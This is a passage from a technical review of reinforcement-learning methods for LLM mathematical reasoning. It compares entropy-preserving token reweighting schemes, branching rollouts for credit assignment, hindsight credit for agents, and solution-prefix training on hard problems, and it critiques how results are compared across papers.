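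*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects rare tokens instead. While policy entropy is below the target of 0.3 nats, the method increases the advantage of the most surprising tenth of tokens in successful rollouts by 10 percent, measuring surprise as $-\log p$. A second version also reduces the penalty on the most surprising tenth of tokens in failed rollouts by 10 percent. When entropy is above the target, training reverts to ordinary GRPO.

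Such a small change can be enough because the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it nearly cancel. Without the entropy target, even a factor of 1.01 slowed the collapse of entropy, factors of 1.05 or more made it grow steadily, and factors of 2 or more made it diverge.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STARE scored 44.2 percent on the 2024 AIME and 23.8 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 37.1 and 17.7 percent for the researchers' own GRPO baseline. The baseline's entropy fell almost to zero in the first 1,000 steps and its accuracy stopped improving, while the STARE run kept improving through 5,000 steps.

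A good part of the gain seems to come from preventing entropy collapse by any means, so targeting rare tokens may not be the reason for it. Luo and colleagues also tried increasing the weight of *likely* tokens in failed rollouts, which raises entropy without singling out rare tokens. This scored 39.6 and 21.6 percent on the two tests. Strengthening rare tokens in successful rollouts was among the best of the eight versions they tested, but all eight beat the baseline on both tests.

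### Lp-Reg

Huang and colleagues designed Lp-Reg to protect rare tokens from penalties. They examined how ordinary GRPO training of Qwen3-14B changed its use of "but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however". By step 256, the model had almost stopped sampling these words when they were unlikely, and produced them mostly where it already gave them a high probability. Huang and colleagues call the low-probability uses *reasoning sparks* and attribute their disappearance to excessive penalties. The pattern could also mean that the model has learned when to reconsider and now does so confidently.

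Lp-Reg tries to use probability to separate these words from irrelevant ones. Within the probability range from 0 to 0.1, words like "wait" had a higher average probability than irrelevant words like "cost" throughout training. The method therefore builds a *proxy distribution* from the model's own predictions by removing every token whose probability is at most 2 percent of the most likely token's and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the threshold is 0.018, so the last token is removed and the other probabilities become 0.909, 0.061 and 0.030.

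The method adds a penalty for moving away from this proxy, but only at tokens that meet three conditions:

- The token's probability is among the lowest 1 percent in the batch (0.5 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model).
- The token is still in the proxy, so the method does not treat it as noise.
- The token's advantage is negative.

The penalty is the forward KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

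The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for any token in the proxy approaches zero. Otherwise, it hardly restricts the model, so the model can still change its preferences among the plausible tokens.

A calculation suggests that this protection is weak. The penalty pushes a token's score up by the gap between its proxy probability and its current probability. For the token with probability 0.03, the gap is 0.0003. If the rollout is one of seven failures in a group of eight, the ordinary update pushes the same score down by 0.38 × 0.97 = 0.37, more than a thousand times as much. In on-policy training, the method rebuilds the proxy from the current model each time, so the gap doesn't widen as the token becomes rarer, and the protection ends when its probability falls below the threshold.

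The penalty could still matter over thousands of steps, because it always pushes in the same direction while the ordinary updates partly cancel out. But the calculation makes it less certain that Lp-Reg works by protecting individual tokens from individual failures.

Huang and colleagues compared Lp-Reg with several of the methods above, using the same training problems and software. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

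| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 47.29 | 51.13 |
| Clip-higher | 8 | 51.48 | 56.16 |
| KL-Cov | 8 | 50.02 | 57.29 |
| 80/20 mask | 8 | 51.49 | 55.88 |
| Lp-Reg | 8 | 50.60 | 57.08 |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.56 | 57.43 |
| 80/20 mask | 1 | 50.73 | 57.51 |
| Lp-Reg | 1 | 52.54 | 60.17 |

On Qwen3-14B, Lp-Reg with one update per batch scored 60.17, 2.66 points above the next-best method and 2.74 above plain GRPO with one update per batch. On Qwen2.5-32B, its lead over the next-best method was 1.05 points. With eight updates per batch, it did not have the best score on either model. In those runs, Lp-Reg differs from GRPO in its clipping as well as its penalty, because it removes the lower clipping limit and raises the upper one to a ratio of 10. The one-update runs test the penalty more cleanly because clipping has no effect in them.

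Training with Lp-Reg was also stable. A run on the 32-billion-parameter model lasted 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours without collapsing. In the version of the paper published in 2026, which covers more model families, Huang and colleagues report relative gains of 3.06 to 7.98 percent in on-policy training. They call the off-policy results "highly competitive".

They also changed one part of the method at a time, again on Qwen3-14B with one update per batch. When they applied the penalty to the 1 percent of tokens with the highest entropy instead of the lowest probability, performance did not improve, and entropy rose briefly before collapsing. This is good evidence that the two kinds of token are not interchangeable in this method. It doesn't contradict the 80/20 mask results, because that mask uses high-entropy tokens for learning and doesn't shield them from change.

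Without the noise filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed. A fixed threshold of 0.02 did better than GRPO but worse than a threshold relative to the most likely token's probability. Applying the penalty in successful rollouts as well as failed ones also beat GRPO, though the model learned more slowly. Reversing the KL divergence did much worse, because this penalizes the model for giving any probability to the tokens the filter removed.

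The filter is a heuristic based on an average difference between two groups of words that the researchers chose, and a particular useful token can be much rarer than a particular useless one. In the divisibility problem, if the model subtracts 6 with probability 0.99 and 12 with probability 0.01, the threshold is 0.0198, so the filter removes 12, the correct step, as noise. Lp-Reg may slow the loss of a choice that is still fairly plausible, but it can't protect one that is already this rare.

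### Do rare tokens already have too much influence?

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, argue that training should reduce the influence of rare tokens. They prove that the gradient from one token, at any layer of the network, lies between two bounds that are both proportional to

$$|\hat{A}|\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. The larger gradients of rare tokens, described earlier for the scores before the softmax, therefore extend to the rest of the network. At a position split 99 to 1 between two tokens, the model samples the rare one only once in 100 visits, but that single draw contributes 99 percent of the expected squared gradient.

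Yang and colleagues tested whether these large gradients disturb other tokens by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and updating it on only some of the tokens. The probabilities of likely tokens (above 0.75) changed more when the update used only unlikely tokens (below 0.25) than when it used only likely ones. After an ordinary update, slightly less than half of the likely tokens in successful rollouts had become more probable, although training was supposed to reinforce all of them.

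That last figure probably overstates the harm. A token with probability 0.999 has almost no room to rise, so a slight change in either direction hardly matters. A rare token's large gradient is also useful when the token was a good choice.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. *Advantage Reweighting* multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 70 percent of its advantage and one with probability 0.99 keeps nearly all of it. *Lopti* first updates the model on tokens with probabilities of at most 0.5 and then on the rest, so that the second update can repair what the first disturbed. On the logic puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over GRPO by 35.9 percent, Lopti by 38.5 percent, and the two together by 46.2 percent.

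This seems to contradict Lp-Reg and STARE. But the methods partly agree, as one can see by separating successful rollouts from failed ones.

| Method | Rare token in a success | Rare token in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Can rise further | No change |
| KL-Cov | Little change | Smaller fall |
| STARE | More credit | No change, or a smaller penalty in the second version |
| Lp-Reg | No change | Some protection, unless the filter removes it |
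| Advantage Reweighting | Less credit | Smaller penalty |
| TACO | Less credit where the model was confident | No change |
| RSI selection | No update if it is far rarer than expected | No update if it is far rarer than expected |

None of these methods increases the penalty on rare tokens in failed rollouts, and several reduce it. They differ mainly on successful rollouts, where STARE gives rare tokens more credit and Advantage Reweighting gives them less. Such a token may have made the correct answer possible or been a mistake the model recovered from.

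The last two methods in the table try to distinguish the cases by comparing a token's probability with the uncertainty at its position. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, reason that an unlikely token may be exploration if the model was unsure, but is more likely an error if the model was confident. Their method, TACO, gives each token a risk score that simplifies to

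$$r = -\log p - H + \log\alpha$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the position and $\alpha$ is a constant below 1. If the score is positive, TACO multiplies the token's credit in a successful rollout by $1-\lambda(1-e^{-r})$, where $\lambda$ sets the largest possible reduction. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, a token at 0.01 keeps its full credit at a position with 3 nats of entropy. At a position split 99 to 1 it keeps 55 percent.

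To show that correct answers can contain errors, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 mark mistakes in successful rollouts from a small Qwen model. At each point they checked in the first 50 updates, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens were in passages it marked as mistaken, and GRPO had rewarded all of them. These counts don't show that a token's rarity is a good way to find the mistakes.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, set out to reconcile Yang and colleagues with the 80/20 mask. They define the *relative surprisal index* (RSI) as

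$$\text{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\log p}{H}$$

The index is 0 when a token is exactly as surprising as expected from the position's entropy, close to 1 when the model was nearly certain of the token, and strongly negative when the token is much rarer than expected. Training uses only tokens with an index between −6 and an upper bound of 0.8 to 0.95. If a position has two equally likely tokens, both have an index of 0 and stay in the update. If their probabilities are instead 99% and 1%, the rarer token has an index of about −81 and is excluded.

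Both bounds mattered on a 3-billion-parameter model. With the full rule, the model scored 21.83 percent on six sets of competition problems, against 18.53 percent with GRPO. It scored 19.14 percent without the upper bound, and 18.45 percent without the lower bound, so that even the rarest tokens counted.

These rules only partly reconcile the two views. They keep plausible alternatives where the model is uncertain and discount surprising tokens where it is confident, which is sensible if most of those tokens are mistakes. But in the divisibility problem, a model that subtracts 6 with a probability of 0.99 is confident and wrong. When it does subtract 12 and reaches 40, TACO cuts the credit for the decisive step nearly in half, and RSI selection discards the step. STARE would probably increase the credit because the token is so surprising.

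Opposite treatments of rare tokens can both improve scores because they start from different baselines. STARE's baseline suffered a severe entropy collapse, which strengthening rare tokens helped correct. TACO's baseline already used clip-higher, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise further, and reducing some of their credit may have removed noise. In the quantile experiments of Wu, Huang and colleagues, the best correction also depended on whether entropy was rising or falling. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* provides newer evidence against damping rare tokens in general. It gives low-probability tokens more weight and reports consistent gains over DAPO.

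### What can be compared across papers?

Comparing a method with scores published elsewhere can be misleading, and many of the competing scores in the STARE paper come from other papers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STARE averaged 65.9 percent, 10.8 points above the DAPO score taken from another paper. But the researchers' own GRPO baseline scored 62.5 percent in the same training setup as STARE, so the method itself added 3.4 points. The rest of the lead over DAPO comes from differences in training data, training length and other settings.

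The number of updates per batch can matter as much as the method. In experiments by Huang and colleagues on Qwen3-14B, reducing GRPO from eight updates per batch to one raised its score by 6.3 points. Plain GRPO with one update beat every method in their table that used eight. A method that improves on GRPO with eight updates may therefore be correcting a problem that training with one update would have avoided.

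The fairest evidence on a method comes from later researchers who run it as a baseline in their own setup, since they have no reason to favour it. Two groups did this with Advantage Reweighting. For the averages below, Lou and colleagues used eight tests, and Lv, Zheng and colleagues used six sets of competition problems.

| Tested by | Model | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
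| Lou and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 28.63 | 29.62 | 31.83 (TACO) |
| Lou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 40.55 | 41.65 | 43.79 (TACO) |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.83 | 14.25 (RSI) |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 18.32 | 21.83 (RSI) |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 28.87 | 31.24 (RSI) |

Advantage Reweighting gained about one point in one setup and nothing in the other, far less than on the logic puzzles. The 80/20 mask also did little as a baseline, changing the average by between −0.7 and +0.8 points in the four cases where these groups tried it. Each study's new method scored highest in every comparison, but it may also lose its advantage when others test it. Another weakness of the RSI results is that the reported upper bound for each model size is the best of three the researchers tried. With the other two, the gains were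 only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Small tests add noise, since one more problem solved on an AIME set raises the score by 3.3 points. Sampling 16 or 32 answers per problem measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Across the three runs of Park and colleagues, pass@32 on the 2024 AIME varied by 2.5 to 7.0 points, depending on the clipping setting. Differences of two or three points between single runs, which are common in this literature, are therefore weak evidence.

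Reporting the best score from a whole run, as Huang and colleagues do, inflates the results. If each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best score among 20 equally good checkpoints will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A method that trains stably for longer also gets more evaluations, and so more chances of a score that is high by luck. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on a separate set of problems would avoid this bias.

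Higher accuracy also doesn't show that a method has preserved useful choices, since a model can improve by becoming more reliable at one approach. Pass@k is more informative, and it improved when Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and when Liu and colleagues used the margin. But longer answers can raise pass@k even if the approaches are no more varied. Yu, Li and Wu measured variety more directly by counting distinct correct strategies, and found that KL-Cov preserved only slightly more of them than GRPO, in one run of each.

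## Can branching at decision points give better credit for a late reward?

Methods that reweight tokens rely on a guess about which tokens mattered, because a rollout passes each position only once and earns a single reward. *Branching* instead collects evidence during training with the resampling test described earlier. The model writes several continuations from each option at a chosen position, and the program compares the options' success rates. This gives the model extra attempts at an uncertain choice and estimates each option's value from the final reward alone.

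Suppose that in the divisibility problem the model has counted 33, 19 and 6 and is about to subtract. The program makes it subtract 12 in four continuations and 6 in another four. Three of the first four reach 40, and so does one of the second four, which notices its mistake. The estimated success rates are 0.75 and 0.25, a difference of 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{4} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{4}} = 0.31$$

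The credit is local because all eight continuations share the same text up to the subtraction, so nothing earlier can explain the difference. But it is noisy, since even if both options had a true success rate of one half, one would still lead by at least two successes in 29 percent of such comparisons. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 38 continuations per option.

Generating a continuation from the middle of an answer takes half as much compute as a full rollout, so eight continuations take as much as four rollouts. Testing ten evenly spaced positions with eight continuations each takes as much compute as about 40 rollouts, five times a GRPO group of eight, and assigns credit within only one answer.

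If one of the options is rare, the program also has to write in the options itself. Suppose it only restarts the model before the subtraction, and the model subtracts 12 just 1 percent of the time. Four continuations will then include that option about 4 percent of the time. The tree methods below restart the model this way. They give it more attempts at choices where several options are already fairly likely, but do little for rare options.

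### Estimating the value of a position

According to Zhang, Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, pioneered the use of resampling to label reasoning steps automatically. It samples several continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses resampling to estimate values within PPO. In place of PPO's second network, it draws $K$ continuations from the text so far, $h_t$, and averages their rewards:

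$$V(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}$$

If two of four continuations from a position succeed, the position's value is 0.5. A rollout that succeeds from there did 0.5 better than expected, and one that fails did 0.5 worse. VinePPO outperformed PPO with a trained value network on both school arithmetic and competition mathematics.

Estimating values by sampling continuations after every token takes far too much computation for long answers. With four continuations per token, a 4,000-token answer would require generating as much text as 8,000 full answers. Practical methods therefore estimate values at only a few positions.

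Zhang also proves that if both options start from the same restored state, and the same model and checker handle everything afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect of choosing one option over the other. The estimate applies only to the current model, which may not yet have learned the steps that follow.

### Choosing where to branch

TreeRL, a 2025 method by Hou and colleagues, branches at high-entropy tokens. It generates six full rollouts, finds the two tokens with the highest entropy in each, and samples two new continuations from each of those positions, giving 30 answers in all.

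He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, give a reason to look at such positions, and also show how little entropy guarantees. They prove that

$$I(o_t;\, r \mid s_t) \le H_t$$

where the left side is the information that the choice of token $o_t$ gives about the reward $r$, given the preceding text $s_t$. Entropy is thus a ceiling on the credit at a position, not an estimate of it, which agrees with the earlier averaging argument.

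The bound gives no reason to prefer the positions with the very highest entropies. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most 0.69 nats of information, so the bound stops rising once a position's entropy reaches that level. The highest-entropy fifth of positions that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B starts at 0.672 nats, so the bound is nearly the same throughout that fifth.

In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) compared ways of choosing where to branch. For each problem in the 2026 AIME, they took one answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, chose four positions in it, and sampled four continuations from each position. Including the original, this gave 17 answers per problem. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer, averaged over five repetitions.

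| Where the branches start | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced tokens | 13.3% |
| Highest-entropy tokens, at least 5% of the answer apart | 14.0% |
| Early steps that get the most attention from later text | 14.7% |
| Highest-entropy tokens, at least 10% of the answer apart | 15.3% |
| Highest-entropy sentences | 17.3% |

Branching at high-entropy tokens did worse than branching at evenly spaced ones because high-entropy tokens cluster. The distance between two chosen tokens was within 5 percent of the answer's length in 23.6 percent of pairs, compared with 8.9 percent for random tokens. Several branches then retry nearly the same choice while the rest of the answer gets no branches. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu found that entropy stays high for several tokens after a decision, which would explain the clustering.

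The best method averages the token entropies within each sentence and branches at the start of the sentences with the highest averages. Yu, Jang and Yu conclude that sentence entropy identifies more meaningful decision points than token entropy, because branching at high-entropy tokens still performed worse when the tokens were spaced out.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With 30 problems and five repetitions of each, the scores correspond to 18 successes in 150 attempts for token entropy, 23 with the wider spacing, and 26 for sentence entropy. The difference of three between the last two could easily be chance. Starting at the beginning of a sentence also lets the model rewrite a whole step, which might help regardless of entropy. A test with randomly chosen sentences would have separated the effect of entropy from the effect of rewriting a whole step.

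More varied text did not ensure that the branches solved more problems, either. Branches from high-entropy tokens differed the most in meaning, according to a text-comparison model, but solved fewer problems than branches from evenly spaced tokens.

### Training on the branches

Yu, Jang and Yu based a training method, DATPO, on sentence entropy. It samples four rollouts for a problem and measures the share $V$ that succeed. It then chooses $\lceil 3(1-V)\rceil$ positions in each rollout and samples $\lceil 4(1-V)\rceil$ continuations from each position, where the brackets mean rounding up. If all four rollouts fail, the tree grows to 52 answers. If two succeed, it grows to 20, and if all four succeed, it stays at four.

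The branching positions cut the tree into blocks of text. The value of a position is the share of correct answers among all those that pass through it, and each block gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}(b) = r(b) + V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start})$$

where $r(b)$ is the final reward if the block ends an answer and zero otherwise. $V(\text{end})$ is zero for such a block. Suppose a block starts where 20 percent of the answers succeed and ends where 80 percent do. It gets +0.6. If the rollout then fails in its last block, that block gets −0.8. GRPO would have penalized both.

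These values are rough. An estimate of 80 percent from five answers has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and Yu, Jang and Yu list this noise as a limitation. DATPO also adds a small bonus for blocks that have positive advantages and differ in meaning from their alternatives, and phases it out during training.

The next table gives average scores on five mathematics tests. The columns for several attempts use pass@8 on MATH500 and pass@64 on the others.

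| Method | 3B model, one answer | 3B model, several attempts | 4B model, one answer | 4B model, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 58.3 |
| TreeRL | 21.7 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
| AttnRL (branches by attention) | 21.3 | 53.0 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DATPO | 22.4 | 54.9 | 31.3 | 60.4 |

Branching at high-entropy tokens did not beat independent rollouts here. TreeRL gained at most one point when the model gave one answer and lost about two points when it had several attempts, while generating 26 percent more text than GRPO. DATPO generated about as much text as GRPO and mainly improved the results when the model had several attempts.

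Much of that improvement seems to come from making more attempts at hard problems. When every problem got a tree of the same shape, the 3-billion-parameter model's score with several attempts fell from 54.9 to 49.8, only 1.6 points above GRPO. The fixed tree also had fewer continuations per position, which may explain part of the drop. In a separate test with plain GRPO, larger groups raised pass@256 after training on hard problems and lowered it after training on easy ones. Giving hard problems more independent rollouts might therefore produce part of the gain, but the study did not compare DATPO with such a method.

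The choice of branching position had a smaller effect. On MATH500, the model trained with branches at high-entropy tokens scored 61.3 percent with one answer and 80.3 percent with eight. Random positions gave 61.5 and 81.6 percent, and positions chosen by sentence entropy gave 63.5 and 81.7 percent.

### When is branching better than more rollouts?

Branches share their opening text, so the same text budget produces more answers. But if the shared opening contains a fatal mistake, most of those answers are wasted. Suppose a correct answer needs a good first half and a good second half, the overall chance of getting both is 1 percent, and the budget is the text of 100 full rollouts. One first half with four second halves uses as much text as 2.5 full rollouts, so the budget allows 40 first halves and 160 answers. The table shows the chance of at least one correct answer.

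| Chance of a good first half | Chance of a good second half | 100 independent rollouts | 40 trees with 4 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 63% | 75% |
| 100% | 1% | 63% | 80% |

Branching helps when the hard step comes after the branching position and hurts when it comes before. More branches aren't always better, since in the middle row, 16 second halves per first half bring the chance back down to 63 percent. In practice, Yu, Jang and Yu found that trees solved more of the 2025 AIME problems than independent rollouts when both generated the same amount of text, even with random branching positions.

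Branching takes longer than you would expect from the amount of text generated, because no branch can start until the first rollouts are finished. DATPO's training took 60.3 hours and GRPO's took 26.3. GRPO could have generated roughly twice as many rollouts in DATPO's training time, and the study did not test whether it would then have matched DATPO's performance.

Branching is therefore most likely to be worth the extra training time when a model reliably gets partway through long answers and then fails at a later step. Independent rollouts are better when the hard part is finding the right approach at the start, or when training time is the main constraint.

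### Steering the model at uncertain sentence boundaries

*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes which options the model tries without growing a tree. It adds a small controller network that acts when a sentence has just ended and the model's entropy exceeds a threshold. The controller uses the model's internal activations to pick a word that opens a certain kind of step, such as a reflection, a contrast or a hypothesis. The program then raises that word's probability to 0.5 before sampling, so a word the model would have written 1 percent of the time appears about half the time.

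Each group contains eight steered rollouts and two ordinary ones. The controller learns from the same advantages as the model. The method explores at uncertain positions but does not estimate the value of each choice there, so every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GRPO, steering raised accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 62.1 to 65.6 percent with one answer and from 79.4 to 80.6 percent with 16. On the 2024 AIME, pass@128 rose from 46.67 to 53.33 percent, or two more problems out of 30. Across two models and two training algorithms, steering's average over all tests was 1.1 to 2.8 points higher than that of the best competing method. Training took 12.6 percent more GPU time than GRPO, and the answers did not become much longer.

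Yang, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on MATH.

| Version | One answer | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without steering | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Full method | 65.6% | 80.6% |
| Random steering word | 63.4% | 77.2% |
| Always "Wait" | 63.9% | 78.2% |
| No entropy threshold | 62.1% | 79.2% |
| No bonus for making the answer more predictable | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Controller not trained beforehand | 64.0% | 79.6% |

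Steering at every sentence boundary removed the whole gain, which is good evidence that entropy helps decide when to intervene. The choice of word also matters, because random words and a constant "Wait" both reduced the number of problems solved in 16 attempts. But steering alone doesn't explain the gain, which also disappeared without an extra reward for correct, steered rollouts whose reasoning makes the answer more predictable. The controller also first learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a head start that the competing methods lacked.

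### Branching when the agent acts in the world

An agent's decisions are tool calls or clicks, and its reward may come dozens of turns later. Restarting an agent partway through a task is harder than restarting text generation, because the program also has to restore the web page or desktop the agent was using.

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) branches on live desktops. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the program groups those that do nearly the same thing, such as clicks in about the same place. The current machine continues with the most common action, and each additional branch runs on another virtual machine that first repeats all the earlier steps. Grouping by behaviour avoids creating separate branches for different wordings of the same action. However, the search follows only the most common groups, so it can drop a rare but useful action.

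A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate successful branches solved 30.3 percent of 300 tasks within eight attempts, compared with 26.7 percent for online reinforcement learning. The branching method took 138 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 184. On the 214 tasks kept out of training, the rates were only 7.5 and 4.7 percent. Because the branching method used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

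### Credit for each turn without restarting

When an agent reaches the same state in several rollouts, GiGPO, a 2025 method, treats that state as a branch point. For example, if four rollouts reach the same page of a web shop, and the two that open product A succeed while the two that open product B fail, GiGPO gives more credit to opening A. This needs no extra rollouts, but it works only if states recur.

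*Hindsight credit* instead uses the outcome to assess earlier actions. HCAPO, introduced by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, shows the model how a rollout ended and scores each action the agent took by the probability the model then assigns to it. It divides each score by the rollout's average and uses the result to weight the reward for that action. It then adds the weighted reward to GRPO's usual advantage.

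| Method, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Web shopping (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

Both methods clearly beat GRPO, but the differences between them are smaller than the variation across training runs. Hindsight scoring took about 8.3 percent of the training time, because the model only has to score existing actions rather than write new ones.

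An action may score highly in hindsight just because it was always likely. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) therefore scores each action with and without the outcome shown, and divides the first score by the second. Suppose a routine action scores 0.9 both times, while a less obvious one rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the outcome is shown. HCAPO's rule gives them weights of 1.2 and 0.8, favouring the routine action. RELACE's ratios are 1 and 3, which become weights of 0.5 and 1.5. RELACE then compares the weighted rewards at repeated states.

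With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE solved 79.43 percent of the shopping tasks, compared with 73.83 percent for GiGPO and 75.78 percent for a version that used only the hindsight score. The GiGPO figure comes from another paper, and results for the same method can vary a good deal between comparisons. For example, GRPO's success rate on the household tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model is 83.33 percent in the RELACE comparison and 77.6 percent in the HCAPO comparison.

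Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that their scores measure "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". An agent that bought a red shirt may have first clicked to reread its description. Knowing about the purchase makes that click look more likely, even if the agent would have bought the shirt without it. Hindsight weights also have no effect on a failed rollout with zero reward, because any weight times zero is zero, so they can't identify the good actions in it.

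Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, can give credit within failed rollouts because they use the known correct answer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model measures how predictable that answer has become. If $d_k$ is the average surprise of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant, the next call gets the credit

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

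A search that halves $d$ gets +0.69, and one that adds nothing gets zero. The credits add up to the total change in the score, so the agent can't get more credit by making redundant calls. Sometimes a search only returns a link, and the answer appears later when the agent opens the page, so the method also passes some credit back to earlier calls.

TRACE raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long web research, from GRPO's 30.0 percent to 35.6 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 36.4 to 42.6 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. A method that compares repeated states scored below GRPO on both models (27.7 and 33.0 percent), perhaps because research agents seldom reach exactly the same state twice. TRACE needs a short answer known in advance. The scores appear to come from single training runs.

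Greater predictability doesn't prove cause either, because a page can make the answer more predictable without affecting what the agent does next. Comparing repeated states can also mislead, since two pages that look identical may have different shopping baskets behind them. Zhang proves that when such hidden differences influence both the action and the result, the visible record may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang recommends checking scores that take little compute against real restarts from a sample of positions. This would take far less compute than branching throughout training and would show how often a score gives credit to an action that made no difference.

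## What happens on problems the model never solves?

Branching and token reweighting both learn from differences in reward, so they need at least one rollout that reaches the correct answer. On many problems, the model never produces one. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO's training set, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model solved fewer than half of the problems.

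The researchers then collected 256 hard competition problems, keeping only those on which the model failed all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. When they retested the untrained model on these problems, 0.57 percent of its answers were correct, and it solved 7.42 percent of the problems within 16 attempts. The model could therefore solve at least some of these problems, but only rarely.

At a success rate of 0.57 percent, about one in 22 groups of eight answers contains a correct one. That was enough for plain GRPO, trained on the hard problems alone, to raise pass@1 on them to 13.55 percent. Other methods should be compared with that figure rather than with zero.

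### Randomness and pass@k training

Qu and colleagues first added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. The model solved about the same share of hard problems within eight attempts as it did with plain GRPO, while entropy rose sharply early in training and never came back down.

Next they raised the upper clipping limit so that rare successes could have more influence. This solved no more problems than the bonus did, and entropy rose again. They say entropy rose because a single update on a rare successful answer takes probability away from the tokens the model used to prefer but isn't enough to make the successful answer reliable, so the model becomes less certain overall. The results depended strongly on where they set the limit.

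The third remedy was to reward the model for pass@k instead of pass@1. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a small increase in $p$ improves it by

$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^k\Big] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 8$, this weight is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Pass@k training therefore gives more weight to hard problems. But the weight multiplies a learning signal estimated from actual rollouts, and if all of them fail, that signal is zero.

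When a rollout does succeed, pass@k training can weaken the signal from it. Suppose we take every subset of four rollouts from a group of eight and give all four a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. If the group has one success, that rollout always earns 1. Of the subsets that contain a given failure, three in seven also contain the success, so each failure earns 0.43 on average. The gap between success and failure shrinks from 1 to 0.57, and with subsets of eight it disappears. In the experiments, larger values of $k$ lowered both the average reward and the share of hard problems solved within eight attempts.

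### Starting from part of a known solution

The method that worked adds a short *solution prefix*, the beginning of a written solution, to the problem and instructs the model to study the prefix and complete the solution. The researchers try prefixes of a few evenly spaced lengths and use the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard-problem prompts include the prefix, and the rest contain only the problem.

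In the divisibility problem, suppose the model subtracts 6 in 99 percent of its rollouts. Telling it in a prefix that each multiple of 15 belongs to both groups would make it much more likely to subtract 12, and correct answers would start to appear. Training then reinforces only the tokens the model wrote itself, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the prefix.

The next table compares this with plain GRPO and with fine-tuning on the same solutions. HMMT is another American mathematics competition.

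| Training | Hard problems, one answer | Hard problems, 16 answers | HMMT 2025, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 29.06% |
| GRPO | 13.55% | 32.89% | 31.04% |
| GRPO with prefixes | 15.50% | 42.53% | 37.81% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 24.50% |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes plus the model's own successful endings | 5.14% | 24.50% | 30.08% |

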